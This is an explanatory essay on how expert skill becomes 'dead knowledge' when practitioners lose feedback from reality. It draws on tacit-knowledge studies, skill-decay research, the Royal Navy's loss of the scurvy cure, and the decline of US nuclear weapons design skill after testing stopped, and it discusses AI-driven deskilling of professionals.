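# Dead knowledge: how expert skill is lost without feedback from reality, and what AI does to it

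## What dead knowledge is and how skill depends on feedback

A monk can chant the instructions for a meditation every morning without ever having meditated, and a monastery of such monks can keep the text intact for centuries. Knowledge is dead when its texts, titles and routines survive but nobody can use it well, check it or extend it any longer. Dead knowledge is harder to notice than forgotten knowledge because outsiders still see books and a teacher.

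Philosophers and sociologists have long written about the problem, usually in relation to crafts or scholarship. It has become a practical question for the professions now that AI systems do much of the work through which people used to become expert. Whether skill survives depends a good deal on feedback, which is information practitioners receive about how their judgement or action compared with the ground truth. Ground truth is what was actually the case, as established without relying on the expert's own opinion.

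### Living, dead and lost traditions

The chanting monks are an example from the writer Samo Burja, whose essay *On the Loss and Preservation of Knowledge* sorts traditions of knowledge by what reached the next generation. A tradition can be any body of knowledge that several generations have worked on, even how to carve wooden toy horses. In a living tradition, such as Burja's example of cryptography, the knowledge has reached people who understand it. In a dead tradition, only the outward forms have been passed on, as with scholars who can recite Aristotle but cannot argue as he did. A lost tradition has not been passed on at all, as with the theology of the Cathars, a medieval Christian movement, which we know only from its critics.

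Burja expects traditions to die unless somebody works to keep them going. Practitioners need ways to check new work against reality and to catch errors made in passing knowledge from one generation to the next, as Torah scribes do when they restart a whole scroll over a single mistake. The principles that generated the knowledge matter even more, because people who have them can rebuild a missing piece or add a new one. Those who have only the results lose a little at every imperfect handover. Burja thinks these principles are almost always too hard to put fully into words, so he emphasizes chains of masters and apprentices. The Japanese builder Kongō Gumi, which Burja dates to the year 578, kept itself going by adopting sons-in-law as apprentices and eventual owners.

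Preventing copying errors does little by itself to preserve understanding. Reciters memorized the Rig Veda, the oldest Hindu scripture, and passed it down with remarkable accuracy for about a thousand years, but much of its meaning still became obscure.

Dead traditions are hard to spot because of counterfeit understanding, Burja's term for the appearance of understanding in someone who can repeat the words but not do the work. It arises when students reproduce a teacher's statements and the teacher cannot tell this from real understanding. Burja blames standardised tests in particular, because the scores eventually reflect skill at taking tests. A craftsman can also cause it unintentionally, by writing down every motion involved in making a toy horse but not how hard to press. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead made a similar complaint about schools a century ago, when he attacked "inert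 ideas" that pupils take in but never use or test.

Burja says explicitly that a living tradition need not be accurate, since its knowledge only has to reach people who comprehend it. A school of astrologers could qualify if its masters corrected their pupils' charts and extended the system to newly discovered planets, even if everything it taught was wrong. Knowledge can also be correct but dead, as when a correct recipe sits in a book that nobody is able to judge. This distinction between living and accurate knowledge fits a little awkwardly with the demand for verification against reality. Burja's examples of verification include Napoleon riding into camp unannounced to review the troops, which let him see them for himself, and an oral examination at a medieval university. An oral examination mostly compares the candidate with the examiners, so a candidate who agrees with them passes even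 when they are wrong.

One reader of the essay argued that it leaves out the most important factor, contact with the world. A farmer who has learned the craft badly gets a poor harvest, and so has a chance to notice the problem every year without the help of any institution. The same reader contrasted martial arts whose students only rehearse set forms with judo or boxing, where a sparring partner soon exposes a technique that does not work. Contact with the world probably explains why some traditions stay accurate better than masters or institutions do, but much expert work does not produce results that regularly expose mistakes.

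### Whether a reader can revive a tradition from books

Another reader doubted that the death of a tradition is so serious, arguing that a curious person can restore one from a book and will probably add something to it, as Renaissance scholars did. Modern enthusiasts have also developed a working martial art by training from the surviving manuals of fifteenth-century swordsmen, though no unbroken line of teachers connects anyone alive to them.

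The case against this rests on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people can use but cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who popularized the term, said that we know more than we can tell. The idea is much older. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic from before the common era, a wheelwright tells a duke that the book the duke is reading is only the leavings of dead men. The wheelwright knows by feel how fast to drive the chisel, but he has never managed to teach this to his son, so he is still making wheels at seventy.

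The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed physicists who were trying to copy a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and he later added five in North America. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on somebody who came from one.

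The details suggest why written instructions were not enough. The physicists who had working lasers did not fully understand them, and one told Collins of having four theories that contradicted each other. Only a visitor with previous experience saw that one laser's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought was insignificant. Learners also picked up requirements that did not exist. One source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one team could not manage. Another team filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

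Some of this was ordinary secrecy. The physicists were competing with one another, and a few admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins also grants that a laboratory could in principle reinvent the laser without reading anything. The study covered only a dozen laboratories and one device, so it cannot prove that tacit knowledge is never passed on in writing. It does show that competent specialists with money, a motive and the literature tried to build the laser and failed.

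*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a similar, later case. Western physicists tried for years to repeat Russian measurements of a property of sapphire, and succeeded only some twenty years after the original work. One thing that mattered was the grease on a thread. A Russian experimenter would grease the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. When a Glasgow group adopted the ear method, they found that only some of them had the right kind of skin.

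An essay on the blog Nintil that retells the sapphire story objects that people treat knowledge that is hard to pass on as if it were impossible to pass on. A cook may be unable to define when a quiche is done, but someone can learn to tell by watching enough videos of the cook at work. Collins proposed that experimenters publish how many months and failed runs a result took, so that others would know what to expect. Nintil presents the idea of teaching expertise through large libraries of examples as a hypothesis that still needs testing, which seems right.

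People can hope to revive dead knowledge, provided they can test their attempts. Someone building the laser can see whether it works, and a fencer who has misread the manual gets hit. A Renaissance reader of Greek geometry could work through the proofs. In cases like these, a book and a stubborn reader may be enough. Someone who tries to revive a meditation practice from its written instructions has no such test, and may end up with a new counterfeit.

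### When feedback, practice or transmission stops

Expert skill can be lost in three ways, which are easy to confuse because they often happen together. People can keep working but stop getting feedback. Skilled people can stop practicing. And newcomers can stop learning while experienced people are still excellent.

Without feedback, practitioners gain experience and perhaps confidence, but not necessarily skill. Psychologists hold that experience produces sound intuition only under certain conditions, including prompt feedback on outcomes. Feedback can be scarce even where it seems plentiful. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes product teams that refine their concepts using simulated customers and screen them with criteria from AI. Every round produces a result, so the team appears to be learning, but the process drifts away from what customers actually want. This is an argument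 about what can happen, and it needs measurement.

The effect of stopping practice is much better documented. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 data points from 53 studies in which people learned a task, left it alone for a time and then took another test. They measured skill decay, the decline of an acquired skill through lack of use, as an effect size:

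d = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

A d of −1 means that the average person has dropped by one standard deviation, to about where the sixteenth percentile stood at the end of training. After setting aside 11 outliers, Arthur and colleagues obtained these averages:

| Time without use | Data points | Average change (d) |
|---|---|---|
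| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Other writers usually cite the abstract, which gives a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after a year. The table puts it nearer 1.3, which would still leave the average person at about the 10th percentile of the original group. But that figure rests on three data points, and the losses in the table don't grow steadily with time. The measured loss was greater in the second week than in the second or third month, presumably because the studies used different tasks, since skills don't recover without practice. Also, 88% of the data came from laboratories.

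The comparison between kinds of task matters more for the professions. Performance fell by an average of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making, and by 0.75 on physical ones. It fell by 1.00 where the studies scored accuracy and by 0.32 where they scored speed. Diagnosis and calculation are cognitive tasks judged mainly on accuracy, so they fall into the categories with the larger losses.

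Later studies also find that skills decay without use, but they disagree with the 1998 analysis about how much. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis limited to research relevant to organisations, found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relation with the length of disuse. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the 1998 analysis on older studies of skills with a motor component. Accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations in the first week, compared with the one standard deviation Arthur and colleagues had found. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 457 reports and estimated that people lose half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months without use, and half their gains in speed after about thirteen.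 Neither version covers purely mental skills, so the claim that they fade faster than physical ones still depends heavily on the 1998 figures.

Most of these experiments also involved recent learners. An expert with twenty years of practice may well keep a skill for longer, and Arthur and colleagues mention a finding that previous experience slowed the loss even among people who had tested equally well at the end of training. People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Tatel describes an early experimenter who learned to type over five months of daily practice, stopped, and tested his own relearning after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. A field loses this advantage once its last practitioners have gone, because nobody is left who once had the skill.

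Practice often stops because something else has taken over the task, and the resulting loss of skill is called deskilling. Harry Braverman made the idea familiar in the 1970s by arguing that managers split the planning of work from its execution, so that each worker needed to know less. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a study of software engineering, applies his concept to automated systems that take over tasks that once required deliberate practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that automation leaves people with the difficult cases while taking away the practice that would prepare them. Not every tool causes deskilling. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, contrasts the map, whose users can still find their way without it, with satellite navigation, which is associated with poorer spatial memory.

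Newcomers differ from experts because they have no earlier skill to lose. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) lists never-skilling, the failure to develop essential competencies, alongside deskilling and "mis-skilling", in which errors or bias in the AI reinforce wrong behaviour. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career, whenever a clinician accepts bad output without checking it. Never-skilling happens mainly during training, and people who never learned a skill cannot later relearn it faster, as those who once had it can.

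The loss of skill is also slow to show. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, argue that experts are becoming people who direct and vouch for the work of machines, and that the judgement this requires has historically been learned in the entry-level jobs that AI seems to be eroding. If they are right, a profession could look healthy until its current senior members leave. *Innovating with Generative AI* likewise predicts that the gap in skill will stay hidden until a truly novel problem turns up. The evidence is thin so far. An article in the medical journal JMIR notes that several papers warn of never-skilling and deskilling, but that few data exist and the reports often seem to contradict each other.

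This differs from obsolescence, in which the world changes and the skill does not. Rousse and Scapini mention cinema's move from chemical photography to digital. A technician who could develop film well could still do so the day after the switch, but had no film to develop. Not every obsolete skill needs to be mourned, but obsolescence is also a convenient excuse for having lost a skill. Burja imagines a country that has forgotten how to make swords and says that combat now favours spears. It may keep saying so until an army with swords conquers it. One way to test the claim is to order a sword. The claim may be sincere if the smiths can still make a good one, but it deserves much more suspicion if they can't. The test has to be done early, because smiths also stop practising a craft that really is obsolete, and after a generation they would fail the test whether or not the claim was sincere.

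## The cure for scurvy, found and then lost

In 1800 the Royal Navy had an effective remedy for scurvy. By the 1870s its ships carried a nearly useless one that sailors called by the same name, and hardly anyone had noticed the difference.

People get scurvy when they go for months without vitamin C. Their gums swell and darken, their teeth loosen, and without treatment they die. Most fresh food contains the vitamin, including fresh meat, but heat, air and long storage destroy it. Sailors who lived on salt meat and biscuit therefore died in huge numbers. *The Conquest of Scurvy* (Lloyd, 1963) reports that George Anson's squadron left with 1,955 men in 1740 to sail round the world, and that 1,051 of them died, nearly all from scurvy.

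### From Lind's trial to the lemon ration

On 20 May 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS Salisbury, picked twelve sailors with scurvy whose cases were as alike as he could find. He housed them together on the same basic diet and gave each pair a different treatment. Lind's *A Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753) and, for the cider, a summary by EBSCO give these results:

| Daily treatment for two men | Result |
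|---|---|
| Two oranges and a lemon, until the fruit ran out after six days | One man fit for duty after six days, the other well enough to nurse the rest |
| A quart of cider | Slight improvement |
| Elixir of vitriol, an acid medicine | Cleaner mouths, no other benefit |
| Vinegar | No remarkable change |
| Half a pint of sea water | No remarkable change |
| A paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients | No remarkable change |

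Accounts often skip from here to a navy free of scurvy. In *Scott and Scurvy* (Idle Words, 2010), Maciej Cegłowski recalls learning at school that Lind proved the cure and the navy then adopted it. Even historians embellish the story slightly. Lloyd writes that most of the other patients died, which isn't what Lind reported.

Lind himself made much less of the trial. *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy* (Hemilä, 2022) points out that it takes up three of the roughly 350 pages in Lind's book. The book concludes that the main cause of scurvy is moist air. The physician John Bachstrom had argued in 1734 that a lack of fresh vegetables was the only cause, but Lind disagreed and gave plausible reasons. Besieged cities in antiquity had held out for months without greens, yet no ancient writer described scurvy. People in parts of the Scottish Highlands went without fresh vegetables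 for five or six months of the year, and scurvy was uncommon there.

Fresh fruit would not keep at sea, so Lind also recommended concentrating the juice by holding it close to boiling for several hours, until the juice of twelve dozen lemons or oranges fitted into a quart bottle. The heat destroyed much of the vitamin C. Cegłowski says that Lind never thought to test the concentrate, and surgeons who tried it later saw no benefit. Captain Cook preferred malt, which contains almost no vitamin C. His crews stayed healthy because he collected fresh food wherever he landed, but he used so many remedies at once that nobody could tell which had worked.

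Ulrich Tröhler, in *James Lind and scurvy* (2003), defends the navy's medical board against the charge that it foolishly ignored Lind for four decades. People were sending the board a great many proposals, and lemon juice was an old one. In 1600 one of four ships sailing for the East India Company carried it, and that crew stayed well while 105 men died on the other three. Tröhler thinks numbers eventually changed opinion. Naval physicians, including Gilbert Blane, began counting cases across whole fleets during the American War of Independence. Then in 1794 HMS Suffolk sailed to Madras with lemon juice in the daily grog and arrived after 23 weeks without scurvy, as Harriette Chick recounts in *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (1953).

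Blane persuaded the Admiralty to issue lemon juice from 1795. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two from 1806 to 1810.

### Why nobody noticed the weaker juice

Around 1860 the Admiralty switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. Lloyd suspects that limes were cheaper, and Cegłowski adds that they came from British plantations. The switch was also easier because people already called the juice of both fruits "lime juice".

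Lemon juice's success was usually credited to its acidity, and limes are more acidic, which also favoured the change to limes. Thomas Trotter, who had campaigned for lemon juice alongside Blane, reported in a letter of 1800 (published as *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid*) that he had cured scurvy with crystals of citric acid, and vouched that they were as good as the freshest fruit. Citric acid has no effect on scurvy, so his patients were presumably getting vitamin C from something else.

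When Chick and her colleagues tested the juices on animals during the First World War, fresh lime juice was about a quarter as strong as fresh lemon juice. The official army and navy samples of preserved lime juice had no measurable effect. In Lloyd's table of later chemical analyses, limes have half the vitamin C of lemons. If that is closer to the truth, processing probably weakened the juice more than the choice of limes did. According to Cegłowski, the navy's juice had stood for long periods in open tanks and passed through copper pipes, and copper speeds up the destruction of the vitamin.

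Sailors could drink this for years without harm because scurvy is slow. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918), the wartime report on those tests, says that four to eight months can pass on a deficient diet before definite symptoms appear. Steamships had shortened voyages, so few crews now went that long without fresh food. A crew that reached port every six weeks would have stayed healthy on lemon juice, on lime juice or on water. In the language of probability,

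P(healthy crew | the juice works) ÷ P(healthy crew | the juice is useless) ≈ 1

When this ratio is close to 1, healthy crews are no evidence about whether the juice works, however many there are. The ratio had been far higher during the Napoleonic Wars, when ships could stay out on blockade for two years. The navy could still see whether its sailors were ill, but their health no longer depended on the remedy, so success in easy conditions hid the fact that the remedy didn't work.

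Neither Lloyd nor Cegłowski gives figures for how long naval crews went without fresh food, so this explanation rests on its fit with the timing and with what we know about the disease. Merchant sailing ships still made long passages, though, and some of their crews still got scurvy. In a letter published as *Correspondence* (1875), Doering, a hospital surgeon in San Francisco, reported 22 men with scurvy from a single British clipper. He concluded that the laws requiring ships to carry lime juice needed strengthening. This was a natural conclusion, because shipowners had a record of issuing adulterated juice or none, so when a crew fell ill, it looked as if the owner had cheated.

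### The Arctic expedition and the wrong lesson

In 1875 George Nares led two naval ships towards the North Pole with plenty of lime juice. By the end of the first winter his expedition was suffering severely from scurvy. Cegłowski describes a sledging party in which half the men were sick within five weeks, and says that some men who stayed on the ship and never missed a dose of juice also fell ill.

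A comparison with an earlier voyage might have exposed the fault. HMS Investigator went to the Arctic in 1850 with lemon juice aboard, and its crew stayed free of scurvy for more than two years. But *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy* (1859), a notice of a book by the ship's surgeon, attributed the absence of scurvy to dry decks, flannel next to the skin, sea bathing and cheerfulness.

According to a question in Parliament in June 1877, recorded in Hansard, the Admiralty's committee of inquiry found that the sledging parties fell ill because Nares, the commanding officer, had left lime juice out of their provisions. Nares rejected this, and the polar history site Freeze Frame notes that diaries show men taking lime juice on the sledges. The outbreak was clear evidence that the lime juice had failed, but the committee attributed it to a lack of lime juice.

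After further failures, some doctors made the opposite mistake and dismissed lime juice and similar remedies altogether. On the Jackson–Harmsworth expedition to Franz Josef Land, which began in 1894, one party ate fresh bear meat without lime juice and stayed well. The men on the ship disliked bear and ate tinned and salted meat instead. Their doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, watched them swallow their lime juice every day, but they developed scurvy and two died. Koettlitz concluded that remedies like lime juice were a delusion and that scurvy was a slow poisoning by "ptomaines", substances that bacteria supposedly produced in spoiling meat. The idea was respectable because bacteria had recently been found to cause several other diseases. It also explained why fresh meat kept people well, which the old belief in vegetables could not explain.

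Robert Scott took Koettlitz to the Antarctic in 1901. The expedition's doctors examined every tin of food before the cook served it, and scurvy broke out anyway. Scott replaced the tinned meat with fresh seal, increased the bottled fruit and had the ship scrubbed, while Koettlitz grew watercress under a skylight. The scurvy disappeared. Seal and cress both contain vitamin C, but anybody who blamed scurvy on ptomaines could take the recovery as proof that the tins had been bad. The feedback was prompt and plentiful, but it didn't help, because the ptomaine theory and the correct one both predicted that fresh seal would work.

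Scott had seal meat boiled repeatedly to make it lighter for his long sledge journey. According to the ptomaine theory, which blamed scurvy on tainted meat, this was harmless, but the boiling destroyed the vitamin C. Scott and his two companions, Edward Wilson and Ernest Shackleton, all got scurvy.

On his second expedition, Scott tested a sledging ration in the winter of 1911. Three men ate it on a five-week journey and came back with no sign of scurvy, so he adopted it unchanged for the journey to the Pole. The ration was biscuit, pemmican (dried meat and fat), sugar, butter, tea and cocoa, and it had no vitamin C. Five weeks was far too short to reveal the deficiency, just as a steamship passage was too short to reveal the state of the navy's lime juice. The polar journey lasted nearly five months. Edward Evans, who led the last party Scott sent back, became so ill with scurvy that he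 could not walk.

Scott and the four men who went on with him all died, but how scurvy affected them is less certain. Chick had little doubt that they had it. Cegłowski calls the evidence strong but circumstantial, since neither Scott nor Wilson recorded any symptoms, and cold, hunger and exhaustion could explain much of what happened to them.

### How researchers recovered the cure

The research that led back to the cure began in Norway, where the government was worried about a disease called "ship beriberi" among its sailors and asked Axel Holst to investigate. In 1907 Holst and Theodor Frølich reported that guinea pigs fed only grain developed loose teeth, bleeding and damaged bones, much like people with scurvy. Fresh cabbage, carrots or fruit juice prevented or cured the disease, but vegetables were much less effective once dried. The choice of guinea pigs was somewhat lucky, because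 most mammals make their own vitamin C and guinea pigs are among the few that can't.

Researchers could withhold fresh food from guinea pigs until a bad remedy failed, whereas ordinary voyages no longer kept sailors from fresh food for that long. They could also vary one food at a time, which Cook had never done. During the First World War, army doctors in the Middle East complained that their lime juice was useless. Chick's group at the Lister Institute in London responded by feeding graded doses of different foods to guinea pigs and monkeys to find the smallest dose that protected them. One monkey developed severe scurvy on 5 cubic centimetres of fresh lime juice a day and recovered when it was given the same amount of lemon juice.

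Meanwhile a researcher named Smith went through the Admiralty's records and found that the Investigator had carried lemon juice and Nares's expedition had carried lime juice. Nobody had checked in the roughly forty years since Nares sailed. The records alone would probably not have settled the matter, since the two expeditions differed in many other ways, but together with the animal tests they made a convincing case.

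Even then, some experts resisted. Elmer McCollum, who discovered vitamin A, argued in 1917 that guinea pigs got scurvy from constipation and that orange juice helped them by acting as a laxative. Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated a substance from adrenal glands and citrus fruit in 1928 and showed in 1932 that it cured scurvy in guinea pigs. Charles King identified it as vitamin C at almost the same time.

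By then, the explorer Augustine Courtauld had properly tested lemon juice. He spent seven months alone in Greenland in 1930–31 with a daily dessertspoonful of carefully preserved lemon juice as his only source of vitamin C, and remained in perfect health.

### Whether there was any understanding to lose

Scurvy is an awkward example of a living tradition that died, because the people who defeated the disease did not understand it. Lind thought damp caused it, and Trotter thought acid cured it. Tröhler calls Lind's method "controlled empiricism", meaning that Lind knew how to compare treatments but had no theory for choosing which ones to compare. A few physicians came close to the modern explanation, including Bachstrom and, in 1842, George Budd, who suggested that the body needed substances besides protein, but the navy did not base its purchases on their ideas.

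The navy had a rule, to issue lemon juice every day, and good figures showing that it worked. People can follow such a rule for decades without knowing which ingredient matters, but then they can't tell which substitutions are safe. Limes were a reasonable substitute according to the best theory the Admiralty had.

Part of the loss was the ability to check whether the juice worked. Blane's generation made long voyages and counted the sick on each ship, so it would probably have noticed a useless batch fairly soon. Nobody was making comparable checks on lime juice in 1870.

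Lloyd seems to overstate the loss when he says that by 1900 knowledge of the causes and even the cure had fallen back to where it stood in 1617. In the Commons debate on Nares, recorded in Hansard's *Navy report of the Arctic Committee*, a speaker called it elementary that a shortage of vegetables promotes scurvy. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), published in the medical journal *The Hospital*, described the same belief as a long-standing article of medical faith and quoted a leading textbook that recommended fresh vegetables or fruit. Doctors on land were also using the cure. In the late nineteenth century, infants in well-off families began to get scurvy because their parents fed them heated cow's milk, and physicians found that fruit juice and green vegetables cured them.

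The cure survived in textbooks and nurseries while the advisers to polar expeditions gave it up. Lind nearly vanished from the medical literature between 1792 and 1890, according to the James Lind Library's *The strange disappearances of James Lind*. That doesn't mean the cure was forgotten too, because a navy can issue lemon juice without knowing who tested it.

Knowledge of which remedies had failed may have been easier to lose than knowledge of the cure. Early in the eighteenth century, an Austrian army surgeon named Kramer, whose troops had scurvy, asked Vienna for help and received a large supply of dried herbs. The herbs did not help, and thousands of soldiers died. Lind recorded this in his book, but during the First World War British authorities were still urging the public to send dried vegetables to prisoners of war.

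## Nuclear weapons design after testing stopped

The United States ran its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992 but kept thousands of warheads and the laboratories that maintain them. Its weapons designers lost the decisive check on their work all at once, whereas the Royal Navy had lost its check on whether lime juice worked gradually, with hardly anyone noticing. The designers saw the threat to their skill coming, argued about it openly, and got a large government programme meant to deal with it.

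The halt in testing has lasted. In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, does this testing, that there are many ways to do it, and that later government statements left it unclear whether Trump meant explosions. In September 2026 a chemical explosion was set off underground at the Nevada test site. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA 2026), which runs the weapons laboratories, said the experiment would help it detect small nuclear explosions. Trevithick (2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*) connected it with allegations that China tests in secret. Experts quoted by Losey (2025, *Experts*) warned that if the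 United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge, which suggests they think tests can still teach something.

### What a full test told designers

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories, mostly from Los Alamos and Livermore, for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They had no security clearance, so they asked about how designers work rather than about the designs themselves. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* contains a version of the study that lists the interviewees.

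Designers relied on large computer programs called codes. The underlying physics was well established, but the codes were approximations. One designer thought they accounted for 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. Designers therefore predicted the result of a test, carried it out, and adjusted the code to fit the measurements. They considered a prediction pretty good if the energy released came within 25% of it. Sometimes nobody could explain why an explosion was much weaker than predicted, or why the code had given the right answer.

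Tests revealed mistakes more readily than their causes, because the explosion destroyed nearby instruments almost immediately and most of the surviving data showed the combined result of everything that had happened. Several models could fit the same data, and one of them might be badly wrong in other circumstances. The laboratories used between 10% and 30% of American tests to investigate the physics rather than to try out a weapon.

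Still, a test usually settled whether a weapon worked, even when a senior designer was sure of the answer. MacKenzie and Spinardi contrast this with disputed experiments in other sciences, where researchers cannot agree on the correct result and so cannot agree on who did the experiment properly.

### Why the knowledge might disappear

MacKenzie and Spinardi begin by arguing that designers needed judgement because their computer codes did not fully match reality. An experienced designer had a feel for which parts of a code to trust and how much it mattered if a weapon had aged or a factory had varied its methods. The interviewees thought this knowledge was largely tacit. One had tried to put it all into a classified textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic".

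New designers learned by working next to older ones. Even with a suitable background in physics, they needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Their seniors reviewed their proposals harshly, and a Livermore designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule. One interviewee counted only about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, and another counted about seventy.

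Manufacturing also depended on designers' judgement. Parts inevitably picked up nicks and scratches, and designers had to decide which mattered. Livermore was handling 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon.

The sociologists also argued from history that if published physics had been enough, the first bomb should have been easy to design once the nuclear material was available. Some of the best physicists alive expected it to be easy. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran Los Alamos, thought three experienced men and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on practical problems that nobody had expected to be hard.

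Later programmes also struggled to copy the American bomb. The Soviet team had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that his scientists had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Britain took five years, even with more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos.

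MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could in part be "uninvented". If designers stopped work for long enough, perhaps two generations, and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge would die with them. A country could build the weapons again later, but it would have to reinvent much of what the documents left out.

They thought the same thing could happen by accident in a country that kept its weapons but stopped testing. Weapons change as materials decay and technicians replace old parts. Eventually people who had never taken part in a test would have to decide whether the changes mattered.

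The United States had also stopped testing voluntarily for three years, starting in 1958. The sociologists' older interviewees remembered colleagues coming to trust the calculations more during that pause, especially once some senior staff had left. One said that people began "to lose touch with reality". After the pause, an underground test showed that designers had severely underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons. These memories were recorded some thirty years later, and weapons designers had reasons to stress the value of tests. But if the account is even roughly right, three years without feedback was enough for confidence to rise while an important error went unnoticed.

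In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future. One of them feared there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons". This is close to what Burja calls counterfeit understanding, except that here an expert was predicting it in their own successors.

### Whether other countries' bombs refute the argument

The most obvious objection is that several countries built nuclear weapons with little or no help from anyone who had designed one. As far as anyone knows, this was true of France and China. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the first tests in all the overseas programmes seem to have succeeded. Livermore's staff could read the files at Los Alamos, yet their first three tests were failures or disappointments. This comparison doesn't prove much, because Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos.

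MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the later programmes were reinventions, and that all of them seem to have taken longer than the American original. The time they took is weak evidence, as the sociologists largely concede, because most of these countries also had to produce the nuclear material, and they differed in money and urgency. The record does show that a determined country can recover the skill without experienced designers to learn from. Los Alamos itself had no earlier designers to consult. But the programmes we know most about could all check their work with a test, so their success is little evidence of whether people can maintain or rebuild the same judgement without one.

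A 1960s experiment at Livermore also seems to count against the argument, but it left out the practical work that had surprised Los Alamos. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the laboratory hired three young physicists because they knew nothing about weapons, gave them only unclassified information, and asked for a credible design. They produced one, but nobody built or exploded it.

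*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, and Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* examine how much new nuclear states depend on tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi had already given some reasons not to overestimate this dependence. Everybody now knows that the weapons are possible, which makes it easier to persist after failures. People can also learn relevant skills in civilian nuclear power, and a country that wanted only a crude weapon might need less judgement. The early programmes may also have lacked ordinary engineering knowledge that could be written down.

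Another objection is that the witnesses were not neutral. Many designers opposed a ban on testing, so it suited them to say that computers could never replace their judgement. However, neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the codes, denied the role of tacit knowledge. Some of the specialists gave good reasons for thinking the codes inadequate. This answers the charge of bias fairly well, but the interviews could not measure how quickly the judgement would fade.

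Supporters of disarmament could welcome this loss of knowledge. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. In 2000 the United States had to start making it again, years after it had stopped, because NNSA had decided to refurbish the old warheads. The plant that made Fogbank had closed its production facility and dismantled everything except a small pilot line.

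The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA knew from the start this was one of the biggest risks in the project. NNSA planned to open a new facility two years early so that staff could relearn the process, to practise on the pilot line in the meantime, and to develop a substitute that was easier to make.

NNSA carried out none of this properly. The facility opened about a year late, and work on the pilot line lapsed when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. NNSA shelved the substitute partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In a review of an earlier refurbishment, it had warned staff against this kind of reasoning.

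In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", but this failed too, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the cost at $69 million:

| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute | $23 million |
| Keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready | $24 million |

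Some accounts give a total of $92 million, but they count the substitute twice.

Los Alamos explained the cause in a 2009 article, which Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile* identifies as "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises it. Most of the people who had made the material were no longer available, so new staff reconstructed the process from historical records. Their Fogbank was purer than the original, but the warhead needed one of the missing impurities, so they had to change the process to put it back.

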